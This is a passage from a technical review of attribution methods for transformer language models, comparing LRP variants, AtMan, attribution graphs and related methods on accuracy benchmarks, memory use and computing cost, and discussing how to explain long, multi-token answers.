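| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Skipping the softmax helped a lot on SST but barely helped on IMDB. You et al. suggest that this is because longer texts contain more tokens that depend on each other.

They also skipped the softmax in only some of the 12 layers, and concluded that the softmax does the most harm in the middle and later layers. The SST results support this, since skipping it in the last six layers raised the correlation to 0.55, compared with 0.29 for the first six. But on IMDB, skipping it in the first six layers also gave 0.29, while skipping it in just the last three lowered the correlation to 0.21, below that of unmodified AttnLRP. Where the error arises seems to depend on the data.

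It's also not clear that leave-one-out is the right standard. A deletion test by You et al. compares removing the lowest-scoring tokens first with removing the highest-scoring ones first, and a larger gap between the two is better. On IMDB, the gap was 3.14 for leave-one-out, 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for CP-LRP. On SST, the three were close, at 0.78, 0.83 and 0.79 respectively.

Redundancy may explain the IMDB result. A long review usually states its verdict several times. Leave-one-out undervalues the words that repeat the verdict, while LRP can still give each of them some credit. If so, some of LRP's disagreement with leave-one-out is an advantage. The IMDB test removed 16 tokens at a time, which would make this advantage more visible. None of these experiments used a model that generates text.

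### Refinements from 2025 and 2026

Earlier forms of LRP gave no relevance to token positions. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that this breaks the conservation rule in models that add a position vector to each embedding. If a number in the combined vector is 3 from the embedding plus 1 from the position, a quarter of its relevance belongs to the position. Earlier methods discard that quarter, but the paper's method, PA-LRP, adds it to the token's score.

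Many recent models instead encode position by rotating the queries and keys in every layer. For these models, PA-LRP takes half the relevance of each rotated query and half that of each rotated key, and collects them separately for each layer. A token's final score is the sum of only the positive parts, so it can't show evidence against the target.

On one perturbation test with film reviews and LLaMA 2-7B, where higher is better, PA-LRP scored 0.796 and AttnLRP 0.779. Positional relevance alone scored 0.771, which Bakish and colleagues take as evidence that positions carry an important signal of their own. But a rotated query also contains information about the token itself, so its relevance isn't purely about position. The improvement may also come partly from how PA-LRP adds up the scores. Without the separate positive sums for each layer, its score fell to 0.759, below AttnLRP's.

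DynamicLRP (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025, *Always Keep Your Promises*) defines rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, from which software builds a model's layers. Existing software needs rules for each type of layer and often a modified copy of each model. DynamicLRP's rules covered 99.92 per cent of the operations in 15 architectures, including Mamba, which isn't a transformer.

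Software for computing gradients doesn't store everything LRP needs. The gradient of a + b is 1 for both terms, so the software doesn't need to keep a and b, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP postpones the division and continues backwards until it finds stored values from which it can recompute a and b. It then divides the relevance and completes the steps it postponed.

For additions, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to the terms' absolute values. If 3 and −1 are added and the output has a relevance of 2, the terms get 1.5 and 0.5, whereas the usual rule gives them 3 and −1. This avoids very large scores when terms nearly cancel, but it hides that the second term reduced the output. Rules for single operations could also make the scores depend on how a programmer wrote the model, which is the problem that You and colleagues describe for products.

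Grad-ELLM (2026) combines gradients and attention differently from Chefer's method. It uses gradients to estimate the importance of each channel (each number in a token's vector) and attention to estimate the importance of each token, then multiplies the two. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) is a method for component attribution, which scores parts of the model.

### A comparison on grammar

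Arras and colleagues compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP with ALTI-Logit, which Ferrando and colleagues proposed in 2023. ALTI-Logit splits the final vector into the contributions of the attention and feed-forward blocks. It traces the attention part back to the input tokens, holding the attention weights constant, but doesn't trace the feed-forward part any further.

The task was to explain a model's choice between a singular and a plural verb. In "the key to the cabinets", a good attribution should point to "key". Arras and colleagues collected about 29,000 examples from natural text and identified each verb's subject with a grammar parser. They counted only examples that the model got right. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens:

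| | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.867 | 0.690 |
| CP-LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |
| Gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Input times gradient | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

No method was best for every model. AttnLRP was clearly the best on Llama, but ALTI-Logit and CP-LRP both beat it on GPT-2. The plain gradient tied with AttnLRP on BERT-base and was barely better than chance on Llama. On the larger model tested from each family, AttnLRP again did best for BERT and Llama and ALTI-Logit for GPT-2, so the pattern is less likely to be a fluke. Arras and colleagues could not explain the differences, since the architectures share most of their components.

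The results for BERT also complicate the case for CP-LRP. It came closer than AttnLRP to leave-one-out on sentiment, but AttnLRP was better at finding the subject of a verb. The two comparisons used different tasks and different standards. A model might also get the verb's number from a word other than the subject, such as "these" in "these keys", and an attribution that correctly pointed to "these" would score lower.

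Errors in marking the subject also affect these tests. Ferrando and colleagues used a similar dataset but marked the first subject in each sentence, even when the verb belonged to a different subject. They reported a score of about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small, using a measure based on how high the subject ranks. Arras and colleagues got 0.81 with the corrected dataset.

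## Memory and computing time

A backward pass scores every token of a prompt at once, whereas AtMan needs a separate forward pass for each token. Deiseroth and colleagues accept the extra computation to save GPU memory. They say that companies using gradient methods often have to leave half of a GPU's memory unused or run a second copy of the model just for explanations.

### What a backward pass has to keep

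In a forward pass, each layer only needs the output of the layer before it. Once a layer has finished, the software can discard its queries, attention weights and other intermediate values. Models that generate text usually keep the keys and values so that later tokens can attend to them. At 16 bits per number, these take only about 134 MB in Llama 3.1 8B for a prompt of 1,024 tokens, compared with 16 GB for the model's parameters.

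A backward pass runs from the last layer to the first, so the values it needs from each layer must stay in memory until it gets there. If a step computes a × b, its gradient with respect to a is b, and with respect to b is a, so both numbers must be stored. A transformer multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values in every layer, and its softmax and feed-forward blocks also need stored values. In Llama 3.1 8B, the attention weights alone take 67 MB per layer for 1,024 tokens, or 2.1 GB for all 32 layers.

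Other steps need less memory. When a layer multiplies its input x by a learned matrix W, the gradient with respect to x can be computed without storing x, because it depends on W, which is already in memory. x is needed only for the gradient with respect to W, which training uses but attribution doesn't need. Software that computes this gradient anyway produces one number per parameter, which can take as much memory as the model itself.

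Memory use depends a lot on the software. On a small image transformer, Lee and Millan Arias measured a peak of 2.1 GB for input times gradient, 1.6 GB for DynamicLRP and 0.96 GB for AttnLRP. They think AttnLRP used the least because its software records only some of the model's operations. Integrated gradients exceeded 12 GB and also ran out of memory when Deiseroth and colleagues tried it. This is probably because the software processed all the points along the path together. Processing them one at a time should need little more memory than a single gradient.

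### Trading time for memory

Gradient checkpointing, which Chen and colleagues described in 2016, reduces how much the forward pass has to keep in memory. The software stores the vectors at a few layers and discards everything else. When the backward pass reaches a discarded stretch, the software recomputes it from the nearest stored layer before it. In a model with 36 layers, the software could store the vectors after every sixth layer and recompute six layers at a time. In total, the recomputation adds about one forward pass.

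Achtibat and colleagues accordingly put the cost of AttnLRP with checkpointing at two forward passes and one backward pass. The memory grows with the square root of the number of layers, according to their table of costs and the documentation of LXT, their software library. (Their text says it grows logarithmically, which is probably a slip.)

For transformers, storing the vectors after every layer is often simpler, because they are small compared with what a layer computes internally. In Llama 3.1 8B, they take 268 MB for 1,024 tokens and all 32 layers. The backward pass then needs the full intermediate values of only one layer at a time. At this prompt length, checkpointing removes most of AtMan's memory advantage but requires one extra forward pass.

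LXT's *Quickstart for the Mathematical Explicit Version* uses checkpointing to run AttnLRP on Mixtral 8x7B with its parameters compressed to 4 bits each. This takes about 30 GB of memory. The model has about 47 billion parameters, so they account for about 23 GB of that.

### Counting passes

Most of the computation in a transformer is matrix multiplication. For every multiplication in the forward pass, a full backward pass does two, one for the gradient of each factor, so it takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Explaining one target over a prompt of 1,024 tokens takes 1,025 forward passes with AtMan and the equivalent of about 3 with a backpropagation method, or 4 with checkpointing. AtMan therefore does about 340 times as much computation as backpropagation without checkpointing. If the software skips the gradients of the learned matrices, the backward pass takes closer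 to one forward pass's computation, which makes the ratio even higher.

Passes can be converted into seconds using a common estimate, also used in *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024), that a forward pass with P parameters and T tokens takes 2PT operations. For 8 billion parameters and 1,024 tokens, that is about 16 trillion operations. An A100, a widely used GPU, can do at most 312 trillion per second at 16-bit precision. At half that speed, one pass takes about 0.1 seconds, backpropagation about 0.3 seconds and AtMan about 108 seconds. AtMan's time grows roughly with the square of the prompt length, because a longer prompt needs more passes and each pass takes longer. At 3,936 tokens, it would take about 26 minutes.

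The next table compares the methods on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. The last column shows what each method requires to compute separate scores for another token of the same answer.

| Method | Forward passes for one target | Forward passes for each further target |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 1 | almost none |
| Gradient, Chefer's method, AttnLRP | 3 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients with 20 points | 60 | 40 |
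| ContextCite | 32 to 256 | almost none |
| AtMan | 1,025 | almost none |
| LIME or Kernel SHAP with 5,000 samples | 5,000 | almost none |

AtMan needs almost no extra computation to explain more target tokens, because each of its passes produces a probability for every token of the answer. For a prompt of n tokens, it takes n + 1 forward passes regardless of the number of targets. If each of m target tokens needs its own scores, backpropagation takes the equivalent of 1 + 2m forward passes, counting each backward pass as two forward passes. The two methods take equal computation when m = n/2, which is 512 target tokens for a prompt of 1,024. If a backward pass takes only as much computation as one forward pass, they are equal at m = n.

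Backpropagation usually needs less computation for questions about a long document, because the answers are rarely half as long as the document. AtMan can need less when the prompt is short and the answer is long. With 30 prompt tokens and 200 answer tokens, AtMan takes 31 forward passes and backpropagation takes the equivalent of 401. These comparisons apply only if the user wants separate scores for every answer token. If one set of scores for the whole answer is enough, a backpropagation method can start from the sum of the cross-entropies and needs only one backward pass.

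### Reusing earlier positions

The figure of 1,025 applies only if AtMan computes every pass from scratch, which isn't necessary in a model with a causal mask. The possible saving is derived here rather than measured.

Suppressing token i changes only the attention scores for its key, and earlier positions cannot attend to that token. Their vectors therefore stay the same in every layer, so AtMan could reuse their keys and values from the unmodified pass and recompute only positions i to n. Suppressing each token in turn would then require computing n(n + 1)/2 positions in total instead of n². For 1,024 tokens, that is 524,800 instead of 1,048,576, or about half.

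The saving is smaller in the attention step itself, because the recomputed positions are the later ones, which attend to the most tokens. The number of query-key products falls by a third, from about n³/2 to n³/3. Tokens near the end of the prompt also take much less computation to score than those near the start. Scoring the last 100 tokens would take about as much computation as 5 full passes, compared with about 95 for the first 100.

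Correlated suppression reduces the saving. If "Ankara" appears at positions 50 and 900, scoring either mention suppresses both, so AtMan has to recompute everything from position 50. In an encoder without a causal mask, any position can attend to the suppressed token, so AtMan can't reuse anything after the first layer.

Liu and colleagues tested this kind of reuse for a leave-one-out method that deletes sentences or paragraphs. In theory, the reuse should save about half the operations, and in practice it made the method about 1.6 times faster. AtMan would probably speed up by a similar amount.

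Two approximations gave much larger savings and, together with the reuse, made attribution more than 300 times faster. The first scores whole paragraphs and then scores sentences only within the best paragraphs. AtMan could do the same by dividing 1,024 tokens into 32 chunks, suppressing each chunk, and then scoring the 64 tokens in the best two. This would take 97 passes, including the unmodified one. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several passages, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. But if two chunks both mention Ankara, each may score zero because the other remains, and the method would discard both before scoring their tokens.

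The second approximation computes the scores with a smaller model from the same family. For answers by a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with the large model's own scores, and those from a 1-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.88. But the smaller model's scores measure how it uses the passage itself, which can differ from how the large model does even when the correlation across a dataset is high. If the large model produces an answer from its training and the small one takes it from the passage, the small model's scores will overstate how much the large model relied on the passage.

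### AtMan's own measurements

Deiseroth and colleagues compared AtMan with Chefer's method on one A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. They used prompts of 128 to 1,024 tokens and models with up to about 30 billion parameters, and ran AtMan's passes one after another. AtMan used about as much memory as an ordinary forward pass, and only slightly more for longer prompts. Chefer's method used more than twice as much and ran out of memory on longer prompts or larger models. But AtMan's running time increased considerably with prompt length.

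In this test, Chefer's method ran with a full backward pass, which probably included gradients for the parameters. Those gradients alone could explain a doubling of memory use. Deiseroth and colleagues repeated the test with gradients only for the attention tensors and reached the same overall conclusion. They see little room for improvement, because even input times gradient, one of the simplest methods, needs over 50 per cent more memory than a forward pass.

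That seems too pessimistic, because checkpointing can reduce memory use. Chefer's method should be able to use it too. To get the scores for one target, the method can multiply the layers' matrices from last to first, the order in which the backward pass reaches them, and discard each matrix after use.

The largest models take up most of a single GPU's memory. In a later comparison, which also capped memory at 80 GB, Chefer's method failed on a model with 34 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, the parameters take 68 GB, which leaves 12 GB for everything else. A method that fails under this limit might work on two GPUs.

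Deiseroth and colleagues say in their abstract that AtMan provides explanations "at almost no extra cost". Their measurements support the narrower claim they make later in the paper, "almost no extra memory cost". The abstract's claim doesn't hold for computation, because AtMan runs n + 1 forward passes instead of one.

### Running the passes in parallel

AtMan's passes don't depend on each other, so a GPU can process several together. Deiseroth and colleagues tested this by explaining 144 image tokens in prompts that averaged 165 tokens. They ran AtMan in batches of 16 and compared it with Chefer's method. Both methods used four-way pipelining, which splits the model's layers into four successive stages. AtMan took 1 to 3 seconds, about ten times as long as Chefer's method.

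From the pass counts alone, one would expect a factor of almost 50. Batching helps because a GPU has to read all the model's parameters for every pass, however short the prompt. With a batch of 16, it reads them once for 16 versions of the prompt. With longer prompts, a single pass already keeps the GPU busy, so batching should help less.

Pipelining also favours AtMan. Its 145 passes fit into ten batches, which can overlap and finish all four stages in 13 steps instead of 40. Chefer's method has only one prompt to process, so three of the four stages are idle at any time. The factor of ten is therefore the difference in waiting time, and the difference in computation is larger.

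Larger batches need more memory, because the GPU must hold the intermediate values of all 16 versions at once. The lowest memory use and the short running times therefore come from different batch sizes, though the extra memory is modest for prompts this short.

Deiseroth and colleagues suggest that the time could fall below a second if idle GPUs shared the work. This would shorten the wait without reducing the total computation, and each additional group of GPUs would need its own copy of the model. Their conference slides from November 2023 list "No additional XAI-workers required" as an advantage of AtMan, which is true if users can accept the longer wait. Scoring chunks instead of tokens reduces the total computation, and Aleph Alpha's default of about 30 scores per prompt needs only about 31 passes.

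### Measurements on Llama 3.1 8B

Lan and colleagues compared MACS with three other methods on a GPU with 80 GB. The model summarised 70 news articles of 173 to 3,936 tokens in up to 512 tokens each. The percentages below are relative to plain inference, meaning generation without any attribution:

| | Peak memory (MB) | Extra memory | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain inference | 16,088 | | 7.46 |
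| AtMan | 16,253 | 1% | 1.66 |
| MACS | 17,998 | 12% | 5.69 |
| AttnLRP | 24,112 | 50% | 3.49 |
| Attention rollout | 42,649 | 165% | 3.04 |

Lan and colleagues report that AttnLRP and rollout use 33 and 62 per cent more memory than plain inference, but these figures result from dividing the extra memory by each method's own total. In their abstract, they also report that MACS uses 22 per cent less memory and has 30 per cent lower latency. These numbers match the differences between the printed percentages for AttnLRP and MACS (33 − 11 and 53 − 23). Calculated directly from the table, the reductions relative to AttnLRP are 25 per cent for memory and 39 per cent for time per token.

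The averages for AtMan and rollout include only the runs that finished. Rollout ran out of memory on some articles, and AtMan could take more than ten minutes. The missing runs were mostly on long articles, so averages over all 70 articles would show higher memory use for rollout and a greater slowdown for AtMan. AtMan's estimated time of 26 minutes for 3,936 tokens suggests how much greater its slowdown would be.

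The speeds also come from different tasks. AtMan produced one set of scores for the whole summary, whereas the other methods produced a new set for every generated token. To produce a single set, AttnLRP would need only one backward pass and would slow generation far less than in the table.

AtMan looks relatively fast here because the summaries are long. It adds about four minutes to a summary of 512 tokens, raising the time from 69 seconds (7.46 tokens per second) to 308 seconds (1.66 tokens per second). An answer of ten tokens would take little more than a second to generate, but AtMan would still need one pass for every token of the article.

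### Fused attention kernels

Fused attention kernels, such as FlashAttention (Dao et al., 2022), are GPU programs that compute attention in small blocks and never store the full table of attention weights. This saves a lot of memory on long prompts, since the table has n² entries per head for a prompt of n tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the tables for one layer take 67 MB at 1,024 tokens, about 1 GB at 3,936 and 69 GB at 32,768.

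A method that uses attention weights can't get them from such a kernel and has to compute them separately. Rollout is affected most because it needs the full tables. For the longest article in the test by Lan and colleagues, the tables of all 32 layers would take 32 GB, or 63 GB at 32-bit precision. The 63 GB of tables and the model's parameters would together fill the GPU, which may explain why rollout ran out of memory.

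But rollout can avoid keeping all these tables by averaging the heads after each layer and multiplying the result into a running product, a single table that takes 62 MB at 32-bit precision. Much of the 165 per cent is therefore probably due to the implementation. MACS, AT2 and AttnAttrib need much less memory because they use only the attention from the positions that generate the answer. For one such position and 3,936 tokens, the weights from all heads and layers take about 8 MB.

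Deiseroth and colleagues implement AtMan by multiplying entries in the table of attention scores, which a fused kernel doesn't make available. Scaling the keys gives the same result without the table. The scores for token i are proportional to its key, so multiplying the key by 0.1 multiplies all of those scores by 0.1. AtMan could therefore scale the key in every layer and pass it to an unmodified fused kernel.

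For the log-additive variant, one can add an extra entry to each query and key. This entry is √d in every query, where d is the original length, log(0.1) in the key of token i, and 0 in all other keys. If the kernel still divides by √d, this adds log(0.1) to the scores for token i and leaves the rest unchanged. Some kernels also accept numbers to add directly to the scores.

Chefer's method is the hardest of the backpropagation methods to run with a fused attention kernel, because it needs the gradient of every attention weight and the kernel returns gradients only for the queries, keys and values. AttnLRP may need only an ordinary fused kernel, although Achtibat and colleagues suggest writing custom GPU kernels for its rules to save memory. When LXT runs AttnLRP as input times gradient, splitting relevance equally between the two factors of a product only scales the gradients, by one half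 for the values and one quarter for the queries and keys.

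## Explaining answers that run to many tokens

So far, the target has mostly been a single token, such as "fries". Many current models write hundreds or thousands of tokens, and much of that text is intermediate work towards a final answer. To explain such an output, a user can choose one token as the target, combine the scores for all the output tokens, or keep a table of scores with a row for every generated token and a column for every earlier token, whether from the prompt or the output.

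AtMan combines the cross-entropy values of all target tokens into one. Deiseroth and colleagues say they average these values, although their formula adds them up. For a given answer, the choice changes the size of the scores but not their order. They call the result a "global explanation" if the target is the model's entire completion.

Averaging the change in cross-entropy over all the tokens of an answer can understate the importance of the evidence for its most important word. Suppose an answer of 50 tokens contains "Ankara" once. Suppressing "Ankara" in the passage raises the cross-entropy of that one token by 5 and leaves the others unchanged, so the average rises by 0.1. Suppressing an instruction to write formally raises the cross-entropy of every token by 0.2, so the average rises by 0.2 and the instruction ranks above the source of the answer. An input word can even score zero if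 it makes one part of the answer more likely and another part less likely.

A table can show these effects separately. AtMan's usual passes already fill the columns for prompt tokens, and each column for a generated token needs one more pass. But with a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the table has more than 600,000 entries, so readers still need a summary.

Choosing a single token has its own difficulty, because the model may find the answer before it writes it. Asked in what country Normandy is located, the model tested by Lan and colleagues wrote "Normandy is located in" before "France", and MACS was already highlighting "France" in the passage during those words. This was typical of MACS, which marked the answer best before the model began to write it in 97.68 per cent of 350 questions. (No whole number out of 350 gives exactly this percentage, so the count may leave out a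 few questions.)

Lan and colleagues call this anticipatory attention. But it is unclear whether they count the step that produces the answer's first token, when the model has to retrieve the answer anyway. A response that restates the question also has many steps before the answer, so the best one is more likely to be among them. The result concerns only MACS, and other methods may peak at different steps.

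### Indirect influence

Suppose a prompt asks for 23 + 58, and the model writes "The sum is 81. Answer: 81". Treat each number as one token. AtMan scores the influence of "58" on the final "81" by suppressing attention to "58" while holding the generated text fixed. The model can still copy the first "81", so the cross-entropy of the final "81" may barely change. In that case "58" scores close to zero, even though the answer depends on it.

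The low score correctly measures direct influence, since the model no longer needs "58" once it has written the sum. But it is misleading if the user wants to know which parts of the prompt led to the answer.

One could suppress "58" and let the model write a new answer. Both numbers might then change, but the wording and length might change too, which would make it hard to compare the two answers token by token.

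Another option is to make the whole output the target. The target then includes the first "81", so "58" gets a high score. But the scores then explain everything the model wrote, not just its answer. If the model tries a wrong approach and abandons it, the prompt words that led to that approach also score high.

### Attribution graphs

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, proposed a method called CAGE that keeps the final answer as the target and traces its influences back through the intermediate text:

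1. For each generated token, score all earlier tokens with an existing attribution method, which they call the base method.
2. Set negative scores to zero.
3. Divide each row of scores by its sum, so that the row adds up to 1.
4. For each prompt token, find all the paths that lead from it to the target. Multiply the weights along each path and add up the products.

The resulting graph has a node for every token and an arrow from each token to every generated token that comes after it. Arrows only run forward, so the graph has no loops. The weights on the arrows into any generated token are non-negative and sum to 1.

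Suppose the prompt is "Add 23 58" and the base method gives these weights:

| | "Add" | "23" | "58" | First "81" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First "81" | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | |
| Final "81", direct weights | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Final "81", all paths to the prompt | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.38 | |

With direct weights alone, "Add" scores three times as high as "58". But "58" also has a path through the first "81", which contributes 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and raises its total to 0.38. The prompt's scores add up to 1 because every path traced back from the answer ends in the prompt.

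If A is the table of weights, with rows of zeros for the prompt tokens, the totals are

Y = A(I − A)⁻¹ = A + A² + A³ + …

A contains the direct influences, A² the paths through one intermediate token, A³ those through two, and so on. Another equation in the paper, read literally, stops at paths through one intermediate token. For a target of several tokens, CAGE adds up their rows. The calculation resembles attention rollout, but it follows influence from one generated token to the next instead of from layer to layer.

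Making each row sum to 1 discards information about how strongly a token depended on earlier tokens. Raw scores of 6 and 3 give the same weights as 0.02 and 0.01. This could matter in the arithmetic example if the base method is leave-one-out. Suppressing the first "81" may have little effect because the model can recompute the sum from "23" and "58", and suppressing either of those may have little effect because the first "81" is still there. The scores for the final "81" would then all be close to zero, and dividing them by their sum would produce weights that reflect noise. CAGE therefore inherits leave-one-out's problem with redundant tokens.

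Because CAGE drops negative scores, it can't show that a word counted against the answer. Walker and Ewetz accept this because negative scores flip signs along a path and cancel each other out. CAGE also divides each row by its sum, because scores that don't sum to 1 can grow very large. They tested both constraints on 100 questions, using a deletion measure for which lower is better. With a perturbation base method and Qwen 3 8B, CAGE scored 0.186 with both constraints, 0.212 without the division, and 0.214 with neither. They conclude that relaxing the constraints consistently makes the results worse, but their table shows that leaving out the division slightly improved the score, from 0.351 to 0.346, with a base method that multiplies attention by integrated gradients.

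### How much the graph helps

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They compared it with a baseline that sums the prompt's direct scores for the target, using the same base method for both. The five base methods were integrated gradients, integrated gradients multiplied by attention, ReAGent, and two methods that replace a sentence with end-of-sequence tokens. One of these two measures the fall in the output's log-probability, and the other measures how far the whole distribution over the vocabulary shifts.

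One of their datasets, MorehopQA, has questions that need several steps. In one example, the model must identify a film's director, then count the letters between the first and last letters of the director's first name. In the Facts dataset, the model lists three of nine claims from the prompt, and the target is two of the three. The Math dataset has short word problems, with the distractor "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences.

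They evaluated the scores with two deletion measures, which track the output's probability as prompt sentences are removed in order of their scores:

| Datasets | Models | Comparisons won by CAGE | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MorehopQA and Facts | The two 8B models | 40 of 40 | 11% |
| MorehopQA and Facts | The 3B and 4B models | 40 of 40 | 11% |
| Math | All four | 40 of 40 | 16% |

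The results are very consistent, but the two measures use the same deletions, so the 40 wins aren't independent. The margins vary a lot. On MorehopQA with Qwen 3 8B, CAGE improved one measure from 0.305 to 0.230 for the log-probability method. On Facts with the same model, it improved the method based on the vocabulary distribution only from 0.185 to 0.184.

The choice of base method can matter more than whether CAGE's graph is used. On MorehopQA with Llama 3 8B, integrated gradients with CAGE scored 0.412, while the log-probability method without CAGE scored 0.341 (lower is better).

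The abstract reports average gains in faithfulness of up to 40 per cent, but that figure comes from a different test on the Math dataset, which counts how many of the relevant sentences receive between half and one and a half times an equal share of the attribution. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons and slightly worse in the other three, all of which involved integrated gradients on the 8B models. Equal shares may be a reasonable expectation for these problems, but a model may not rely equally on every relevant sentence.

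All these results are for sentences, although the definitions also work for tokens. For the two base methods that use integrated gradients, Walker and Ewetz average the token scores over each pair of sentences. The three perturbation methods can replace whole sentences. Either way, the question "What is 23 + 58?" gets a single score, which doesn't show whether both numbers mattered. Averaging can also dilute the score of one crucial number in a long sentence, or let positive and negative scores cancel before CAGE removes the negative ones.

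Scoring whole sentences also causes errors when CAGE traces influence along paths. Suppose a request for a cheerful tone changes the wording of an intermediate sentence, and the final answer depends on a number in that sentence. CAGE multiplies the two influences and attributes the answer to the request, even though the number would have been the same without it. Scoring tokens separately would reduce this error. Walker and Ewetz did not test AtMan as a base method, but its table could supply the token scores.

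### Tracing long reasoning

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured how much intermediate reasoning interferes with attribution. They had Qwen 3 8B retrieve several facts from a long text, with and without written reasoning, and used AttnLRP to explain its correct answers. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the attribution rose from about 80 per cent to over 90 per cent. The share of relevant prompt tokens that ranked in the top tenth fell from 26 per cent to below 10 per cent. This ranking excluded generated tokens, so the fall shows that AttnLRP ranked the prompt tokens less accurately relative to one another.

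Their method, FlashTrace, starts from the answer, then uses the scores of the reasoning tokens as weights for a new target. In the arithmetic example, the first round would point mainly to the first "81", and the second would trace where that "81" came from. FlashTrace avoids a separate calculation for every target token by adding up the attention from all of them to an earlier token and multiplying the sum by that earlier token's transformed value vector. Even one additional round improved the results. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure how much of a token's representation reaches the target, not the token's causal effect.

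A limited number of rounds can still miss evidence that reaches the answer through many weak paths. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example from a model that reasons about images. An officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct influence, 51st by its strongest path, and 2nd when they added up all paths. Their method, VTRACE, uses almost the same sum as CAGE but can give longer paths less weight and doesn't make each row sum to 1. On six visual reasoning benchmarks, they report an 18 per cent improvement on a deletion test that covered both images and text. Part of this improvement comes from a separate step that rescales the image scores relative to the text scores.

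*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes the whole response as the target, including the reasoning, which avoids tracing paths between generated tokens. It runs the model on the original prompt and again with all the tokens of interest replaced by end-of-sequence tokens. A modified backward pass then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among those tokens. This pass replaces each gradient with the average slope between the two runs, so an input whose effect has levelled off can still get a score even though its gradient is zero. The scores can be negative, and they add up to the measured difference.

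On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace scored best of seven methods on 10 of 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks in one deletion measure and on 11 in another. FlashTrace did better in the first measure on the three tasks that asked for several keys. The deletion tests somewhat favour DeltaTrace because, like DeltaTrace, they replace prompt tokens with end-of-sequence tokens, and they rescore the whole response, which is the quantity DeltaTrace's scores divide up. But DeltaTrace also found more of the marked evidence than FlashTrace on all ten synthetic retrieval and variable-tracking tasks. On Qwen3.5-9B, which combines ordinary attention with a recurrent memory, DeltaTrace beat FlashTrace on 9 of the 13 tasks in the first deletion measure and 12 in the second.

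Other work applies attribution to reasoning in larger units. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) splits reasoning at blank lines and multiple-choice prompts at line breaks, so each answer option can get its own score. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) computes attributions for reasoning by models including gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B. For the Qwen and Gemma models, it includes only cases where the full reasoning did better than no reasoning and the computation didn't run out of memory. The memory limit probably excludes many of the longest cases.

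An attribution method can trace an accurate path through the reasoning without showing that the text explains what the model did. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens* that reasoning tokens store the state of a computation and can lead to a correct answer without being a faithful explanation when read as text. A high score for an intermediate sentence is evidence that the answer depended on its tokens, but the model may not have used them as their wording suggests.

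## Tests against answers and objects marked by people

A localisation test compares an attribution with something people have marked, such as the words in a passage that answer a question or the outline of an object in a photograph. Apart from a few illustrated examples, Deiseroth and colleagues judged the quality of AtMan's scores only by such tests. In their 2023 results, AtMan had the highest precision of the methods they compared, on both text and images. How much this result means depends on how they calculated precision and what an uninformative attribution would have scored.

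### Precision and recall as shares of relevance

Let xᵢ be token i's score, and let yᵢ be 1 if people marked the token and 0 if they didn't. For each example, the AtMan paper calculates

precision = Σ xᵢyᵢ / Σ xᵢ

recall = Σ (xᵢ / max x)·yᵢ / Σ yᵢ

Precision is the share of the total relevance that falls on marked tokens. Recall is the average score of the marked tokens after scaling all scores so that the highest in the input is 1. The paper averages each over all examples and calls the results mean average precision and mean average recall.

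These names are confusing, because "average precision" normally refers to a measure that uses only the ranking. To calculate it, one goes down the list from the highest score, notes at each marked token what share of the tokens so far are marked, and averages these shares. The two measures can disagree completely. In the examples below, a passage has 150 tokens and people marked three of them:

| Scores | Precision | Recall | Ranking-based average precision |
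|---|---|---|---|
| Every token 1 | 2% | 100% | no ranking |
| Marked tokens 2, all others 1 | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| One marked token 9, the other two 0, the unmarked tokens 1 in total | 90% | 33% | 34% |

The second row has a perfect ranking, but its precision is barely higher than the first row's. The third row has high precision because one marked token has nearly all the relevance, even though the other two marked tokens rank last.

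*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), a benchmark of computer-generated images, reports both kinds of measure. Its "relevance mass accuracy" corresponds to AtMan's precision, and its "relevance rank accuracy" uses only the ranking. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of graph neural networks, recommends the area under the precision-recall curve for continuous scores, which also depends only on the ranking. Lan and colleagues later tested AtMan on Llama 3.1 with a ranking measure, so their figure isn't comparable with those below.

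The AtMan paper's formulas only make sense if no score is negative. If a marked token scores 3 and an unmarked one scores −1, precision is 3/2, or 150 per cent. AtMan, input times gradient and integrated gradients can all produce negative scores. The software presumably removes them or takes absolute values first, and this choice could favour one method over another.

The first row of the table is a baseline that the paper doesn't report, a uniform map that gives every token the same score. Its precision equals the marked share of the input, and its recall is 100 per cent. The map contains no information about the model, so a method's precision is impressive only as far as it exceeds the marked share.

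### Answers in a passage

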